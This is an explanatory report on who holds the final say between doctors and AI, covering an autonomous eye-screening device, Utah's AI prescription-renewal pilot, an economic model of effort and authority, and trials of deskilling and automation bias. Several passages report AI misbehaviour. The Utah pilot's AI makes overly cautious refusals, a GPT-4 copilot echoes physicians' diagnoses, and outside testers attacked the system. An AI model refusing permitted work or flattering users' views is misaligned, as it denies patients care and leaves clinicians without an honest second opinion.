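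Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist, founded the company. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff with no experience of photographing eyes took the pictures after about four hours of training. The software either reported more than mild retinopathy and recommended a visit to an eye specialist, or recommended another screening in twelve months. A specialist reading centre independently assessed the same patients' eyes using more detailed images.

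Among the 819 people with complete results, the software caught 87.2% of those who had more than mild disease, against a preset target of 85%, and cleared 90.7% of those who did not, against a target of 82.5%. It could give a result for 96.1% of patients whose eyes the reading centre could grade.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have more than mild retinopathy, about the same share as in the trial. At the accuracy measured in the trial, the software would refer 248 people, 174 correctly and 74 needlessly. It would send the other 752 home for a year, including 26 of the 200. An eye specialist will soon identify the needless referrals, but nobody will re-examine the 26 missed patients until their next screening unless they develop symptoms and seek help. The software therefore has the most authority over the patients it clears.

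A more sensitive setting would miss fewer sick people but refer more healthy ones. The company chose the setting and the FDA authorised the device based on the trial, so a clinic that buys it cannot change the setting to suit a long waiting list or an unusually sick population. The authorisation also excludes some patients, such as those already diagnosed with retinopathy. This exclusion is also a deferral rule, which the clinic's staff must apply before they take a picture.

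The company has accepted an unusual degree of responsibility. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020), Abràmoff, Tobey and Char argued that the creators of such a system should assume liability for harm from its diagnoses, provided the clinic uses it properly and for its authorised purpose. The company says it does so and carries malpractice insurance, which puts much of the burden on the party that set the threshold. A family doctor who never sees the retina does not have to defend a judgement about it, but she still has to make sure that the right patients get screened and that those referred can see a specialist.

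### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah is trying a similar division of cases for prescriptions. In October 2025, the state signed an agreement that lets an AI from Doctronic, a medical chatbot company, renew prescriptions. The service started in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. For Doctronic, the state agreed not to enforce its ban on unlicensed practice when the software authorises a renewal within the agreed limits.

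The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which kept its "draft" heading after the parties signed. The software may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. A list of 192 drugs covers common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as birth control. It also includes some drugs that are not low-risk, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat.

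A patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The software checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. If everything fits the clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal. It must pass the case to a doctor licensed in Utah if the database shows a different dose, the information conflicts, the request falls outside the guidelines or the case is too complex. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

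Doctors' checks on the approved renewals diminish in three phases. The last column gives the level on Liu and Liu's clinical scale.

| Phase | Patients | When a doctor checks a renewal | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every one, before it goes to the pharmacy | A2 |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every one, afterwards | A3 |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% a month, afterwards | A3 |

Phase 2 removes the case-by-case approval required in Phase 1. A doctor who finds a mistake in Phase 2 can phone the patient, but the patient may already have taken the tablets. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) allows each move to the next phase only if the previous phase was consistently safe. The agreement names the measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for any of them, so officials have to judge what is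 safe enough.

### What the first results show

About seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported results from the first five months. Every case was still going to a doctor. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. A second doctor looked at the cases where the first asked for more information, and one or the other accepted 97% of the recommendations. Doctors considered 31% of the AI's refusals to renew "overly cautious".

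At those rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would not approve about 65 of these, and about 22 would still lack any doctor's approval after the second review. The AI would decline the other 280 requests, including about 87 that doctors would have been willing to renew.

The method behind the 97% figure favored the AI. A second doctor reviewed only the recommendations the first had held back, so the second review could only raise the rate of agreement. The doctors also relied on information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it hadn't asked about. They worked for Doctronic, though the state has since begun an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, and that most disagreements carried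 mild risk.

Evidence on harm and benefit is still limited. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers who attacked the system had found potential weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients were better off. Because a doctor was still approving every renewal, the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone.

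### Who can move the line

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious decisions, which would move the threshold. Ideally, the system would then approve renewals for only the 87 patients in 1,000 whom it had held back without good reason. But unless the software can tell the two groups apart, it might also approve renewals for some of the 193 whom the doctors agreed it should hold back.

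It is unclear whether the company would need permission. The state's AI policy director must approve in writing any change to Doctronic's plan. But the plan gives no figures for its "predetermined safety thresholds" for complex cases, and it already provides for regular updates to the system's "safety parameters". The state would probably notice a large change, since it receives monthly counts of approvals, refusals and doctors' agreement. The company still appears to have most of the real authority over which patients reach a doctor, while the state has formal authority over the drug list, the phases and whether the pilot continues.

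According to Medical Economics (2026), patients pay $4 for a renewal, and Doctronic can offer a free video visit with a doctor to those the AI does not clear. Each of those visits costs the company money, which gives it a reason to clear more people. But a lawsuit or a cancelled pilot would cost it far more, which gives it a reason to be cautious.

Doctors outside the company had little influence at first. The head of the medical licensing board said that he and his colleagues had learned of the programme from news reports (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked for the programme's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state replied the next day that patients must still see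 a clinician at regular intervals. It refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor reviewed every decision, but that reason applies only to Phase 1. The board can advise but cannot stop the pilot.

In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, the director of the state's AI office said his department "draws and redraws those lines all the time". The slides for the board list the adjustments it has made since then: the removal of one drug, outside validation of Doctronic's data, tighter requirements on health records and clearer terms on liability. The office has also set up a working group with the board.

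Under the agreement, the licensing division will not discipline the doctor whose name appears on a renewal merely for being the named prescriber and relying on the AI, as long as she has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Without this protection, she would be a clear case of accountability-authority asymmetry, because she would answer to her licensing body for a renewal that the software had decided. Patients keep their right to sue. Doctronic says its malpractice policy covers the AI, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet settled whether the company is responsible in the way a prescribing doctor would be.

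The original agreement ran for twelve months from October 2025 and could be extended once, for up to a year. In October 2026, the state added three pilots. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists them as covering first prescriptions for acne, further prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that they could eventually operate without human review. The acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because a patient below the threshold may get a drug that no doctor chose for her. In a renewal, a clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the drug, so a wrong approval continues a plan that once made sense.

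## How the final say changes human effort and skill

A doctor's error rate depends partly on how carefully she examines a case, and she may take less care if the software will decide anyway or is nearly always right. A rule that divides cases between them by comparing their error rates overlooks this effect because it treats hers as fixed. Economists have worked out who should have the final say when that choice affects how hard people work, and experimenters have begun to test their predictions. A longer-term worry is that people who rely on AI may become worse at working without it.

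### A model of authority and effort

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model of bosses and subordinates. A principal, such as a hospital, chooses whether a human agent, such as a doctor, or an AI will have final authority over a decision. If the decision is how to treat a patient, the hospital would gain most from one plan and the doctor from another, perhaps because that plan is easier for her to manage. At the outset nobody knows which plan is which, and some plans are so bad that doing nothing is better than picking at random.

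The model uses these quantities:

- ***E*** is the AI's reliability, the chance that it works out what every plan is worth. When it succeeds, it picks the hospital's favourite.
- ***e*** is the doctor's effort, which is also her chance of working out what every plan is worth to her. It costs her *g(e)*, and each extra bit of effort costs more than the last.
- ***B*** and ***b*** are what the hospital and the doctor gain from their own favourite plans.
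- **α** (alpha) is the share of *B* that the hospital still gets from the doctor's favourite.
- **β** (beta) is the share of *b* that the doctor still gets from the hospital's favourite.

The hospital first gives authority to either the doctor or the AI. The doctor, who knows how reliable the AI is, then decides how hard to work. Whichever of the two lacks authority reports its findings, and the other makes the final decision. If neither has found anything, the patient gets no treatment and both payoffs are zero.

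A doctor with final authority picks her own favourite when she has found it and otherwise takes the AI's recommendation, if there is one. The payoffs are then

*hospital: eαB + (1 − e)EB*

*doctor: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)*

If the AI has final authority, its choice stands whenever it has one, and the doctor's work counts only when the AI has failed:

*hospital: EB + (1 − E)eαB*

*doctor: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)*

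The doctor works up to the point where a little more effort would cost her as much as it would gain her. Writing *g′(e)* for the cost of that extra effort, the two conditions are

*when she has authority: g′(e) = (1 − Eβ)b*

*when the AI has authority: g′(e) = (1 − E)b*

Since β is at most 1, she works at least as hard with authority as without it. In both cases she works less as the AI improves. When she has authority, a better AI gives her a better fallback if she finds nothing. When the AI has authority, a better one leaves fewer cases in which her work matters.

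For example, suppose α is 0.8, β is 0.6, both stakes are 1, and the disutility of effort is *e*²/2. The doctor's effort is then 1 − 0.6*E* when she decides and 1 − *E* when the AI decides.

| AI reliability | Her effort if she decides | Hospital's payoff | Her effort if the AI decides | Hospital's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
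| 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.728 | 0.40 | 0.728 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.778 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.854 | 0.10 | 0.908 |

Without an AI, the doctor always finds her favourite plan, which is worth 0.80 to the hospital. If the hospital gives her an AI that succeeds half the time and leaves her in charge, her effort drops to 0.70 and the hospital gets 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.71. The doctor is better off, because the saving in effort raises her payoff from 0.50 to 0.545. Putting the AI in charge would give the hospital 0.70. It would have got 0.90 if she had kept working at full effort under the AI's authority, so the whole loss comes from her working less.

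If a hospital uses AI, it should leave the doctor in charge when the AI's reliability is below 0.60 and put the AI in charge when it is higher. But putting the AI in charge is better than having no AI only when its reliability exceeds 0.75, and leaving an AI-assisted doctor in charge is better only when it exceeds 0.80.

The working paper's shortcut for this cost function would give the AI the final say at every level of reliability, but it appears to invert the ratio of the doctor's two effort levels. The table therefore uses the effort conditions directly.

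The result that a mediocre AI can be worse than none depends on the doctor always finding an answer when she works alone, so that the AI mostly gives her a reason to do less. If effort were twice as burdensome, she would find an answer alone only half the time, and the hospital would get 0.40. Adding an AI with a reliability of 0.50 would then raise that to 0.605 under her authority and 0.60 under the AI's. The hospital should still switch authority at a reliability of 0.60. The choice of who should decide is therefore less sensitive to the burden of effort than the choice of whether to use the AI.

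### Four kinds of AI

Athey and colleagues use the model to classify AI systems by who has the final say and whether the employer would want a better system.

| | AI has the final say | Person has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Employer wants a better AI | Replacement AI | Augmentation AI |
| Employer wants a worse AI | Unreliable AI | Antagonistic AI |

Replacement AI is good enough to take over the decision, and the aim of further training is to remove the person. Augmentation AI suits a workplace where the AI is fairly weak, the employee wants much the same things as the employer, and she reduces her effort only slightly when the AI improves. In the worked example, the hospital has a use for augmentation when the AI's reliability is between 0.40 and 0.60. In that range, the doctor should be in charge and each improvement in the AI raises the payoff, but the hospital would still do better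 with no AI.

The other two types, unreliable AI and antagonistic AI, are stranger. With unreliable AI, the employer gives the system the final say but deliberately limits its quality so that the person stays ready for the cases it can't handle. With antagonistic AI, the person has the final say, and the employer chooses a system whose recommendations she will dislike, so she works harder to avoid having to settle for them.

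Athey gave a less contrived example of antagonism in an interview with Miller (2020). Suppose some hiring managers prefer applicants who resemble them. An AI trained on their past choices would keep them happy, whereas an unbiased one might provoke them into reading every application so they could argue for the candidates they prefer. The managers would work harder, but hiring might not become fairer. Letting the AI overrule them would deal with the bias but leave them little reason to make an effort.

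A hospital could hardly defend giving its doctors bad advice on purpose. The model is more useful as a warning to buyers that the AI with the best laboratory scores may not lead to the best decisions on a ward. A hospital can check this by testing each product with the staff who will use it.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua ran that kind of test on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job and chose which applicants to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from the records of people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew the right answers.

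He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, right about 85% of the time, or almost perfect. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and practised with it before judging the 32 applications that counted. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The figures below add each AI's estimated effect to the average for recruiters without one.

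| AI | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 72.3% |
| 75% accurate | 30.2 | 75.4% |
| 85% accurate | 18.8 | 74.4% |
| Almost perfect | 18.8 | 84.8% |

Recruiters spent about 11 seconds less on each application with the 85% AI than with the 75% AI, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. This fits the prediction that people do less as AI improves. But the model also predicts that any AI will reduce effort, whereas recruiters with the weaker AI took one and a half times as long as those with no AI. They may have spent the extra time reconciling its recommendations with their own opinions. Dell'Acqua also measured effort by how many times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application, which barely differed between the groups.

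The evidence for the experiment's best-known finding, that recruiters did better with the worse AI, is weak. On the decision to interview or not, the two groups were one percentage point apart, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The gap was clearer on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, but the p-value was still about 0.05. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit from the 75% AI. They also gained less than other recruiters from the almost perfect one, because they were more inclined to rely on their own judgment.

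Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the recruiters who used the 85% AI would have done about 11 points better if they had accepted everything it recommended. They intervened too much as well as paying too little attention. Collins also notes that Dell'Acqua described the two systems in different words as well as different numbers. One had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other had performed "well" and made "some". The recruiters may have reacted to the wording. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

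Adding a person often reduces accuracy. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that is updated as new studies appear, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. This average covers many tasks and older AI systems, so results in a particular hospital could differ.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) gives a firmer estimate of how far effort falls, from a much larger experiment. In the first stage, 1,501 paid members of the public each judged whether 30 statements were true or false, with the help of an AI that gave the probability that each was true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave even odds. Some of that gap may arise because statements that are easy for the AI tend to be easy for people too.

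The second stage avoided that problem by showing the AI's estimate for some randomly chosen statements and hiding it for others. Showing the estimate reduced effort by 9% to 11%, depending on whether the researchers measured time, clicks on a search link or reported use of outside sources. But accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.3%, so the estimates improved accuracy more than the loss of effort reduced it. This is good evidence against the idea that employers should usually keep their AI mediocre, at least for a task like this one.

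Agarwal and colleagues got the best results by giving people the final say on fewer statements. The AI decided the statements it was confident about, and people judged the rest. Accuracy was 74.9% when people saw the AI's estimates and 74.7% when they didn't. The experiment used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, involving people would add almost nothing to accuracy on this task.

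None of these experiments tested the model's central choice, because people kept the final say on every case they saw. The experiments show how effort changes with the quality of the AI, but not how much further it would fall if the AI could overrule the person.

### The cost of keeping people alert

People may do less without being lazy or confused. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept the AI's answer or work the case out for herself. If she is acting rationally, she accepts whenever

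*her accuracy − the AI's accuracy ≤ cost of her effort ÷ (her reward for being right + her penalty for being wrong)*

This is much like the rule a clinic might use to divide cases, but the costs and stakes are the doctor's own. Suppose a right answer is worth $2 to her, a wrong one costs her $8, and working the case out costs $1 in effort. The effort is then worthwhile to her only if it makes her more accurate than the AI by more than 10 percentage points. She would accept the answer of an AI that is right 85% of the time even if she would be right 94% of the time herself. That could be a bad choice for the patient, who has more at stake.

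An employer can try to get a reviewer to check the AI's work by raising the reward or the penalty, but this gets more expensive as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes a result by Bastani and Cachon, who found that under certain payment schemes the cost of sustaining human effort can grow rapidly with the AI's accuracy. For example, an employer might pay a bonus for each mistake the reviewer catches. If the AI improves from one mistake in every 20 cases to one in 1,000, the bonus has to be 50 times larger to make checking each case equally worthwhile.

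People also respond to how good they think the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI's ability affect where they put their effort, and therefore whether a better AI improves joint results. A hospital that upgrades its software may need to tell staff where the new version still fails, as well as how much it has improved.

### Telling doctors who is responsible

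Holding someone responsible is another way to raise the stakes. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested whether holding doctors responsible improves their decisions. Liu and Wu recruited 105 licensed physicians through a Chinese online platform, randomly assigned them to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group.

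Doctors each worked through ten written cases from China's medical licensing exam, half easy and half difficult. For each case, they gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning. If the two diagnoses differed, they could change their own. The groups differed in what they were told about how responsibility was split between the doctor and the AI's developers. In the group Liu and Wu call "dynamic responsibility", doctors received reminders of responsibility specifically when they and the AI disagreed.

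| Group | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | 0.150 |
| Doctor fully responsible | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| Doctor and developers equally responsible | 0.496 | 0.383 |
| Responsibility cues at disagreement | 0.717 | 0.040 |

The doctors who received cues when a disagreement arose got about seven cases in ten right, compared with six in the control group. The difference was 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference, but they may have already assumed they were.

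Splitting responsibility equally seemed to reduce accuracy, but the evidence is only suggestive (p = 0.07). The effect on confidence is much clearer. When doctors split responsibility equally, their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility may have made each doctor feel less responsible, although they did not measure this.

The four groups were about equally accurate before they saw the AI's advice, so the later differences in accuracy came from how they used it. Doctors in the equal-responsibility and disagreement-cue groups changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, but one group ended up with the lowest accuracy and the other with the highest. Liu and Wu do not report how often the AI was right, so we cannot tell whether the most accurate group had learned to recognise the AI's mistakes or had simply accepted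 more of its correct answers.

The study is small, and an online exam has no patients, time pressure or lawsuits. The study also tested statements about responsibility rather than accountability in Bovens's sense, since no forum could call the doctors to explain themselves. The reminder may have worked simply by prompting the doctors to look again at the right moment. In a hospital, such reminders might lose their effect once doctors had seen hundreds of them, a risk Liu and Wu acknowledge.

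The researchers registered their plan on a public platform before collecting data but entered the study in a clinical trial registry only afterwards. The journal's editor judged the risk of bias to be low and made an exception to the usual rule, but advised readers to treat the claims about the main outcomes with care. A larger trial in working hospitals would be worthwhile because adding a well-timed reminder is easier than changing liability law.

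### When the AI is switched off

A doctor who has been putting in less effort can put in more the next day, but she can't regain a lost skill that quickly, and she may discover the loss only when the AI fails. She would then still have the formal authority to overrule the AI, but not real authority, because she would lack the knowledge it depends on.

The best-known evidence of skill loss in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to inspect the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date of the examination. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before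 the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced (226 of 795) and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards (145 of 648). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

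However, the study was observational, and Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which would tend to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. The researchers could adjust for these differences but not for every other possible difference between the two groups. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel.

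With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was below their unassisted rate before the AI was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. The AI may have made up for only part of a loss of skill, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the detection rates both with and without the AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matters more for preventing cancer, hardly changed.

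Even if the AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues similarly argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in that time for reasons unrelated to the AI. They suggest that relying on the AI may have left the doctors less motivated and focused when working without it. That would be a loss of effort rather than ability, and a reminder might reverse it more easily than retraining would.

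The study also raises a problem for measuring the benefit of AI. A meta-analysis it cites found that AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points across 20 randomised trials, but this would exaggerate the benefit if the doctors in those trials had become worse at working unaided. In Poland, AI appears to have added about three points when only the later examinations are compared (25.3% with AI against 22.4% without), but nothing when the comparison is with the period before it arrived.

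In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and focus on other parts. They argued that this becomes unsafe when a hospital fails to preserve the abilities it will need if the AI is absent or misleading. They recommended measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular practice with the AI off.

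How much practice is worthwhile depends on how often the AI will be unavailable and how badly the doctors would perform without it. In the worked example, if reliance on AI had doubled the cost of the doctor's effort, an outage would leave the hospital with a payoff of 0.40 instead of 0.80. Practising in simulation rather than on real patients avoids the risk that patients miss out on whatever benefit the AI provides.

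Another letter raised the concern that trainees who learn to wait for the AI's marks might never develop the habit of searching the whole bowel. The Polish study included no trainees, so it could not test this. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials. The paper had proposed randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work periods with and without AI in random order. Such a trial could distinguish a lasting loss of skill from a temporary lapse in attention by checking whether detection recovers after a few weeks with the AI off.

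## How AI advice moves the person with the final say

When the AI is wrong, a doctor's skill protects her patients only if she uses it. If she drops a correct diagnosis because the AI suggests a different one, the software has real authority over the case, even though she signs the record. Researchers can measure this influence by asking for her judgement before and after she sees the advice.

### Counting changes of mind

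When a question has a right answer, a helpful switch is a change from a wrong first judgement to a right final one, and a harmful switch is the reverse. The gain from the advice is the number of helpful switches minus the number of harmful ones.

The table shows how an imaginary doctor does on 100 yes-or-no cases, first with a good AI and then with a poor one. She gets 80 right on her own. She keeps any answer that the AI confirms. When the AI disagrees with her, she switches to its answer in 60% of the cases where it is right and 50% of those where it is wrong.

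| | Good AI | Poor AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 70 | 50 |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 10 | 30 |
| Doctor wrong, AI right | 15 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 10 |
| Helpful switches | 9 | 6 |
| Harmful switches | 5 | 15 |
| Right final answers | 84 | 71 |

The good AI raises her score from 80 to 84, but it would have scored 85 alone. The poor AI lowers her score to 71. She is no more likely to accept wrong advice than before, but the poor AI disagrees with her right answers three times as often. A doctor who could always tell whether she or the AI was right would score 95 with the good AI and 90 with the poor one, so even an unreliable adviser is useful to someone who knows when to ignore it.

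If the judgement is a number, researchers can calculate the weight on advice:

*weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)*

Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's stroke risk at 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 60%, and settles on 30%. She has moved 10 of the 40 points towards the AI's estimate, so she gave its advice a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. The weight doesn't measure whether she was right to move.

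Counting how often people agree with an AI exaggerates its influence. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians could see a wrong suggestion from the AI in 51 consultations, and their own diagnosis matched it in 29 (56.9%). In another 47 consultations, the AI was also wrong but the physicians could not see its suggestion. Their diagnosis still matched the AI's mistake in 19 (40.4%). Much of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, and the difference between the two rates could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

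Within a single case, influence usually runs only from the software to the doctor. The software produces its output before she responds, and her objections do not change it. Two colleagues who disagree may each persuade the other, but a doctor who disagrees with a fixed recommendation can reach agreement only by changing her mind. Her decision may help train a later version of the software, but that does not help her current patient.

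A chatbot can revise its answer to echo the user's, which leaves it little chance of correcting the user's mistakes. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians a customised version of GPT-4 that was supposed to analyse each case independently and then compare its conclusions with theirs. The researchers later examined 29 cases in which the physician had answered first and 29 in which the AI had. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the physician went first, compared with 3% where the AI did.

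### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept automated output instead of looking for evidence themselves. Hospitals that rely on doctors to catch software errors need to know how strong this tendency is. Researchers at the University of Marburg in Germany tested it by making an AI system steadily worse while people were using it.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, recruited 48 participants. They call them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were more experienced doctors. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The instructions said that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but the researchers had edited its answers so that it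 got nine of the first ten recordings right, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen came from a different recording, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The others had to classify each sound without help first, and could then revise their answer after seeing the AI's. Requiring an initial answer is an example of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think a case through before they can accept advice.

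Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten recordings to 58% in the last. The participants who first classified the recordings alone showed no detectable decline before they saw the advice, so the recordings had not become harder. In the last block there were only two possible answers and the AI always gave the wrong one, so every human mistake matched the AI's answer. Participants' final answers therefore matched the AI's 42% of the time, although they would have made some of those mistakes unaided.

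Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the share rose to 37.5%. Participants' trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, but their confidence in their own answers fell by about as much. Those who made their own judgement before seeing the advice became less confident in that judgement, although they remained just as accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

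In the last block, participants who had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's got 52% right, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Each group had only 24 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the researchers had predicted a gap in the opposite direction.

Few real systems would collapse within 40 recordings, and a doctor on a ward could examine the patient. Nearly half the participants also reported no professional experience. But Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference to the results, and a doctor on a busy ward might find a slower failure even harder to notice.

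Training people to use AI does not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received its normal recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

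The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores average all six cases, so the difference was probably much larger in the three with planted errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all. Because both groups had access to AI, the trial can't show whether the doctors with flawed advice would have done better without AI advice.

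Doctors might still discover that a system is wrong by watching what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which 223 physicians had that opportunity and mostly missed it. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

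In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug was useless. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Effective drug (105 physicians) | Useless drug (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
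| Rated effectiveness, "high" group | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low" group | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Acting on the labels could produce evidence that seemed to support them. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others, because more of the first group got the drug. To notice this, a physician would have to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. But this can't fully explain why the physicians believed the labels. In the second experiment, the two groups recovered equally often whatever the physicians did, and the physicians still thought the drug worked better for patients with the favourable label.

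Vinas and colleagues concede that following the label may have been reasonable at first, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the AI was experimental. Doing so was harder to justify after 60 patients. The experiments had no comparison group that received the same labels from a human colleague, so they do not show that the physicians deferred because the labels came from an AI.

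An older experiment suggests that much of the effect comes from receiving advice at all, whether from an AI or a person. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, two of which were wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but half the physicians thought it came from an AI. Wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI but followed it just as much, which suggests that people's opinions of a tool are a poor measure of its influence on them.

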